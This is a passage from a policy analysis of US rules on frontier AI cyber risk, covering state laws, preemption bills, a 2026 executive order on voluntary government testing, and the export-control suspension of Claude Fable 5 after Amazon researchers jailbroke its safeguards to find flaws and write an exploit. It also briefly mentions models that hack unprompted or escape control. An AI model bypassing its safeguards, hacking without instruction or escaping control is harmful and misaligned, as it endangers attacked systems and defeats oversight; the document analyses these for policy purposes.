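State attorneys general can also use consumer-protection laws that long predate frontier AI. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a company that sells AI to hospitals, over allegations that it had exaggerated its product's accuracy. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children. Neither case involved hacking, but the Texas theory could apply to a developer that told customers its safeguards were stronger than its own tests had found. It would be harder to use on behalf of a hospital whose network was attacked with the help of a jailbroken model, since the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer or relied on its advertising. It would also be difficult to use against a company that makes no specific claims.

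### The attempts at preemption

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching a new version to the annual defence bill, with President Trump's support (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). They dropped it after protests from state lawmakers, unions and parents, among others. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

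Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. The main court fight has been over a Colorado law, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer published by Addicting Info in October 2026. That law is meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems, so the outcome may be a poor guide to how courts would treat frontier safety laws.

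In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would impose federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws. The freeze could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI said the draft was widely disliked and opposed it as written, but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

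In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected to the preemption that remained. The group also pointed out that the bill, unlike SB 53, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

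By November some members of both parties had moved towards keeping state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. Under such a law, developers would have to meet the federal minimum everywhere and any stricter state rules. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day. Neither proposal had published bill text yet.

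### One national rule or several state rules

Frontier models are sold nationally, and a jailbreak works the same way in every state. Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road" for developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, because the federal government has the intelligence agencies and CAISI's testers, and a state emergency office has nothing comparable. A developer dealing with an attack might also prefer to report to one expert agency rather than to several states.

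The patchwork is still fairly small, however. New York copied most of California's law, and both states let their regulators accept a federal standard for incident reporting instead of their own. The different reporting deadlines, 72 hours and 15 days, are a nuisance, but a company can meet the shorter one. The burden would grow if more states wrote their own definitions or if New York's office issued detailed rules. California's legislators evidently saw some merit in uniformity, since SB 53 displaces recent city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

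The best argument for state rules is that they already exist. Anthropic would have preferred federal legislation but supported SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington" (its statement appears in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). States can also try different approaches before Congress settles on one, a role that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares to that of laboratories. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about 200-fold during a three-year freeze on state rules.

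A freeze on state AI laws would remove little existing protection against jailbreak-enabled attacks, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act hardly cover hacking that a person directs. It would mainly stop states from closing that gap. A single federal rule would be the better option if it covered human-directed attacks and required safeguards of some minimum strength. If it only repeated California's definitions, states would lose the power to improve on them and gain little in return.

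The chief sponsors of the three state laws do not think such legislation is enough. In a September 2026 letter about models that escape control, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the leading AI companies to coordinate the pace of development and wrote that such efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". SB 53 covers that risk more fully than it covers jailbreaks.

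## The US executive order on voluntary testing before release

Without a statute from Congress, the White House has relied on developers' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government test their most capable models for hacking ability before release, but places no duty on them.

### From repeal to testing

After taking office in January 2025, Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which he had called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. His administration kept the testing institute that the Commerce Department had set up under Biden and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Otherwise it showed little interest in safety rules, which it thought would slow American companies in their race with China.

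Claude Mythos Preview changed this in April 2026. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director met twice with industry late that month about the security concerns such models raised. The office was also discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments use. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called "a sharp change" of approach.

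Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of invited AI executives, but he called the signing off. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft, cites a Politico report that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had raised objections with him the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that reviews could slow companies down and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Another explanation in the press was that the leading chief executives could not attend. (Some accounts, such as Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order*, wrongly say that Trump signed the order that day.)

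The order he signed twelve days later was nearly identical. The main change cut the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft already contained, word for word, the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, so that clause had evidently not satisfied Sacks.

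### Which models the order covers

The order applies to "covered frontier models". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 instead use computing power to define the models they cover.

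A capability threshold suits cyber offence better than one based on computing power, but the order's threshold is secret, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model meets it. The developer can find out only by asking the government, which the order does not require it to do.

Under the order, a participating developer can ask for a determination, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The partners are meant to use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive such tools.

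Under the order, the 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", but press reports usually describe the period as ending at public release, which may be much later.

### What the government tests

The benchmark measures only what a model can do. The order does not mention jailbreaks or call for tests of whether a model's safeguards hold. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* also describes tests of capability, namely whether a model can find and exploit flaws or chain steps into an intrusion. The detailed framework that followed in August is secret and could include safeguard tests, but the press accounts of it do not describe any.

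This omission is serious for jailbreaks because two models with the same hacking ability would get the same designation even if one took several months to jailbreak and the other took an afternoon. The EU's code calls for both kinds of test.

The timing also makes safeguards harder to test. A developer that shares a model a month before its first partners receive it may not have finished the classifiers it will use for the public version. In August, officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, which would help if the government decided to test safeguards too. The order's maximum of thirty days is also rather short, since it is roughly the minimum that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations.

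### Blocking, reporting and prosecution

The order does not require developers to block anything or to report attacks or jailbreaks. It instead requires the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud.

Prosecution puts the blame on the person who wanted the harm and does not require a regulator to judge dual-use requests in advance. But it comes after the attack and works only on people whom American police can identify and arrest. The state-backed hackers behind the 2025 Claude campaign are unlikely to appear in an American court. Prosecutors would also need evidence of how the attacker used the model, which often only the developer has.

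The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. This could reduce the harm from a successful jailbreak, since a hacker gains less from a model if defenders have already fixed the flaws it finds.

### CAISI's agreements and the shift to the White House

Government testing predates the order. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and allow experts from other agencies to take part.

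By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, adds that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Developers would be unlikely to do this unless they trusted the testers. The announcement does not specify how many evaluations concerned hacking or whether any led a developer to delay or change a release.

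The order gave the main role to the NSA, and CAISI's position has weakened since. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public learns. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST's list of updates shows that CAISI kept publishing assessments of Chinese models, so the pause seems to have mainly affected American ones.

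CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its official remit still includes voluntary agreements and "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By 8 November the centre had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to the president's staff may make it harder for the centre to publish results that embarrass a company the president favours.

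### The August framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said it "was complete by the deadline". On 4 August, officials presented it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been relying largely on memory.

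The public knows about the framework only through people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a version that day in which a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models and was never likely to influence Chinese developers. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. These precautions are sensible because the test copy may have no safeguards. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

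Much of this was still vague five weeks later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that companies did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source said the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The final text also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face. The White House said it was still working with industry on implementation. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

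There is no official list of participants, and in August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI worked with the government before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they are evidence that large developers cooperate, but not that the framework works.

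The clearest change since August came in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. It calls for independent audits, internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, and a board-level committee at each company to review its progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but no means of enforcing it was announced, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The audits could in principle examine safeguards against jailbreaks, but the reported terms deal more with models that hack without being instructed to, which was the scandal of the summer.

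### For and against the voluntary form

Supporters of a voluntary scheme most often argue that testing now is better than mandatory testing that arrives years late, and Congress's slowness to legislate on AI supports them. The president also had little choice. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that he could not have created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

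There was another quick option. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that developers could give CAISI new models a few weeks before release, which would need no new legal power. CAISI was already doing much of this. The order added the NSA's expertise and gave the government a formal role in choosing early users, but it also brought months of uncertainty about who was in charge.

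The need for cooperation is a stronger argument for voluntary testing. Developers know their models best, and testers need their help to remove safeguards and bring out a model's full capabilities. A company that feared a ban might share less or share later. Trump said it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. But voluntary cooperation works best with companies that are already careful, and a reckless developer can decline to take part.

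The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and the test might reveal attack methods known to the NSA. But these grounds don't explain why the government also hides the procedure, since it could keep the test questions classified and still publish who qualifies, who reviews the model and what happens afterwards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry the government's approval will become a commercial advantage for the few companies taking part.

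Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the standard, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the benchmark classified and cost fairly little, since the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

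The scheme's main weakness is that a bad test result has no required consequences. If the NSA found that a new model could break into well-defended networks, and that anyone could jailbreak it in an hour, the order would not let the agency delay the release or demand better safeguards. The order also sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the findings or never submits the model. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict or withdraw a model once it has found a serious risk.

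### Whether voluntary terms bind in practice

Several critics think the scheme is already compulsory. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reach much the same conclusion. Their main evidence is that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline ten days after the order, and that OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners "at [the government's] request". It released the model generally 13 days later, after the administration had approved it.

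This looks a lot like licensing, but the pressure came from export controls. The order itself gives officials no way to punish a refusal. So a developer that wants to resist would have to challenge the export controls and could not rely on the order's clause against licensing. The order also says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Lawyers have suggested that testing could become compulsory over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says it could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". This could plausibly happen through procurement. If agencies bought only models that had been through the tests, any company that wanted government customers would have to take part.

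There is little evidence so far that the government's buying power pushes developers to accept testing. The order does not make federal contracts depend on it. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI models during procurement, and this evaluation could become a condition of contracts. The Pentagon testing plan of early May would have gone further, but it did not appear in the order. The government did use its buying power against a developer when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models. But that dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, not testing, and it went to court instead of producing a quick concession.

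Even a firm procurement rule would have limits. It would affect companies that sell to the government much more than those that sell only to consumers or publish their models for free. It would also require only what the tests cover. As long as the tests measure only capability, a developer could pass them and win the contract with safeguards that are easy to jailbreak.

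## The export control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, after officials learned of a jailbreak, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, an order by President Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the licence requirement was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The episode is also the best evidence so far of what happens when a government responds to a jailbreak by forcing a model off the market.

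### From release to restoration

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
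| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. that day. Its less powerful models stayed online.

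*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and that the company promptly told Anthropic. By its account, Jassy then mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

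The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic say that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and provided no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials before the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and defended the safeguards. Officials say that he asked for more time and information but would not promise to withdraw the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

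Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday, but they continued. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that there had been "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter let the approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back five days later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

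### What the Amazon researchers found

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. This description comes from Anthropic, because Amazon declined to discuss the details.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, had already described the flaws the company had seen demonstrated as minor and previously known. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help on these tasks.

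However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A technique that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on a hard one that Haiku 4.5 could not do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its most powerful models, but its announcement does not describe any attempt to try the technique on harder tasks.

Several outsiders agree with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which she got from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had helped in just the way defenders need. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter argued that other leading models have the same problem Amazon had flagged, according to Axios' *Cyber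 leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June.

On the day of the release, the head of UK AISI's red team wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic said in a statement that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. This was consistent with UK AISI's finding, but the statement did not mention the institute's progress.

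Amazon has said little in public. On 30 June Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the most important aim of these safeguards is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research" with the models. She said that Amazon's red team had helped improve Fable 5's protections and that the latest version further reduced the risk of misuse. She did not describe the jailbreak or say whether the order was justified. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the government acted against only one developer.

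### The government's case

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter of 12 June, so the government's case is known only from officials' interviews and posts. The most detailed account came from Trump's adviser David Sacks, who wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the protections that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused (Tom's Hardware). Sacks also described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

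A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The agency's conclusions are not public. Anthropic disputed how much the technique unlocked but never denied that it worked, so proof of a working bypass would not settle the dispute.

Officials also answered the point about weaker models. One told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. This distinction is reasonable because a jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle unlock much stronger abilities than a jailbreak of a weaker model. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic had also said less than three months earlier that no existing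 safeguards were sufficient for a public release of such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Officials who had heard those warnings were surprised when the company treated a bypass as minor. Still, they have not published evidence that the Amazon technique reached the stronger abilities.

The jailbreak of Fable 5 was probably not the only reason for the order, because it does not explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency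 export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked.

Critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier, and Sacks had long accused the company of fear-mongering. Sacks denied that the disputes were connected, and the public evidence isn't enough to settle the question. A letter setting out the government's reasons would have made its motive easier to judge.

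### Whether the same standard would halt every release

Anthropic's main objection was that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It argued, much as CNAS does, that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak. A developer can only make narrow jailbreaks less useful, make universal ones hard to find, and monitor its service to catch any that succeed. To help with monitoring, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says some customers dislike.

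Whether the objection is right depends on the standard, which Commerce never stated. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer could meet that standard, so Anthropic's prediction would come true. But Commerce eventually accepted a fix for the particular technique, and a developer can supply that kind of fix within weeks. Officials also said that their concern applied only to models at the Mythos level or above. A rule limited to that level would have affected few models in June, although it would cover more companies as their models improve.

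The order could also make companies less willing to look for jailbreaks or report them to the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers may become less open with officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon told the developer first and the government second, and a product it sells then went offline for more than two weeks. Any duty to report jailbreaks would work better if companies could report minor ones without risking a recall.

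### How the export control worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of sensitive goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes rules that apply to everybody, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this order used a familiar tool with unprecedented breadth.

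News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The words "wherever located" depend on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a controlled model's parameters to a German engineer working in its San Francisco office on a temporary visa, that would legally be an export to Germany. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

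The rule fits parameters well, because whoever has them can run the model, but it fits the use of a chatbot much less clearly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A customer of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the parameters or the code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

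Commerce could reply that access counts as a release because it allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation differently.

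Rozenshtein, a law professor, identifies a more promising theory. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit that the model writes for a foreign customer might therefore be controlled technology. But under this theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards fail to stop such outputs, which was the point in dispute. Also, Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

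The letter had other legal problems. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country and identified no military use. It also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public notice process that comes with this power. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

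Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the text became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court probably had little left to decide.

### How well export law fits a jailbreak

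Even with a firm legal basis, export controls would be an awkward tool for this problem because they restrict people by nationality, while the danger of a jailbreak depends on how someone uses it. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationalities, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the Amazon technique while cutting off a British hospital. Nolan reports that British hospitals were among Fable 5's users, according to a member of Parliament.

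The controls also applied only to Anthropic's models. Someone who wanted to find the flaws described in the Amazon report could still use GPT-5.5, or Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer needs no American licence. Meanwhile, Glasswing partners lost a tool for protecting their own systems. Under a strict reading, the controls would even have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from repairing the models.

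The letter's main advantage was speed, as only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the models' suspension. If criminals had been using a universal jailbreak to attack power grids, few people would have objected to the legal theory. Export law also makes sense when the worry is that a foreign government will get hold of a model, which may be why officials used it. But the suspected Chinese access concerned who could use Mythos, and cutting off the suspects would have addressed that more directly than barring every foreigner.

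### The new classifier and the safety margin

A new safety classifier ended the dispute. Anthropic trained it with the government's help to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

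Anthropic explains why it considered the original jailbreak minor by placing cyber requests on a scale from harmless to harmful, with the safety margin just beyond ordinary programming. Ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, lie past the margin, and clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits, lie further along. The classifiers are meant to block everything from the margin onwards.

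Because of the margin, a user who gets just past the classifier reaches only probably harmless content, and has to get much further to obtain real help with an attack. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so it expected many minor bypasses. It considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor in this sense.

That judgement is plausible for simple, known flaws that other models can also find. But Anthropic classes searching for security flaws as ambiguous on its own scale, beyond the margin, and a working exploit seems closer still to the harmful end. The company does accept that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach ambiguous behaviour. The severity of a jailbreak therefore depends on exactly what the model produced, which outsiders cannot easily check without the Amazon report.

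The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for this, so it is hard to weigh the disruption against the security benefit. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. The security benefit may also be small. In Anthropic's comparison, the models that found the same flaws included Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, an attacker gets much the same answer.

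The 99% figure also covers only one technique. It measures how well Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it is little help in estimating how long a skilled attacker would need to find another. Independent tests of safeguards try to measure that time.

Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts praised safeguards that its Secretary had treated as a national security problem. But Anthropic is the only public source for this claim. Lutnick said in a statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The statement confirms that Commerce was satisfied in the end, but it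 doesn't include the test results.

### What Anthropic promised

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and reporting malicious activity (DW, citing Reuters). Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments the same day.

- It will give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities, with help from Anthropic's staff.
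- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It will also provide its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order set up.
- It will create teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for official tests.
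- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, run a programme for outside researchers to submit them, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating their severity.

The first two commitments fill important gaps. The executive order of 2 June covers only a model's capability, while Anthropic also offers its safeguards for testing. California's SB 53 does not require developers to report jailbreaks that have not yet caused harm. Anthropic says it will report significant ones, but it sets no deadline beyond "quickly" and decides for itself which jailbreaks are significant.

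The pressure on Anthropic to keep these promises comes from Lutnick's letter, since no statute enforces them. In it, he reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep officials happy, which may not require stronger safeguards. The letter also places no duty on other developers.

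### What a lawful blocking power would need

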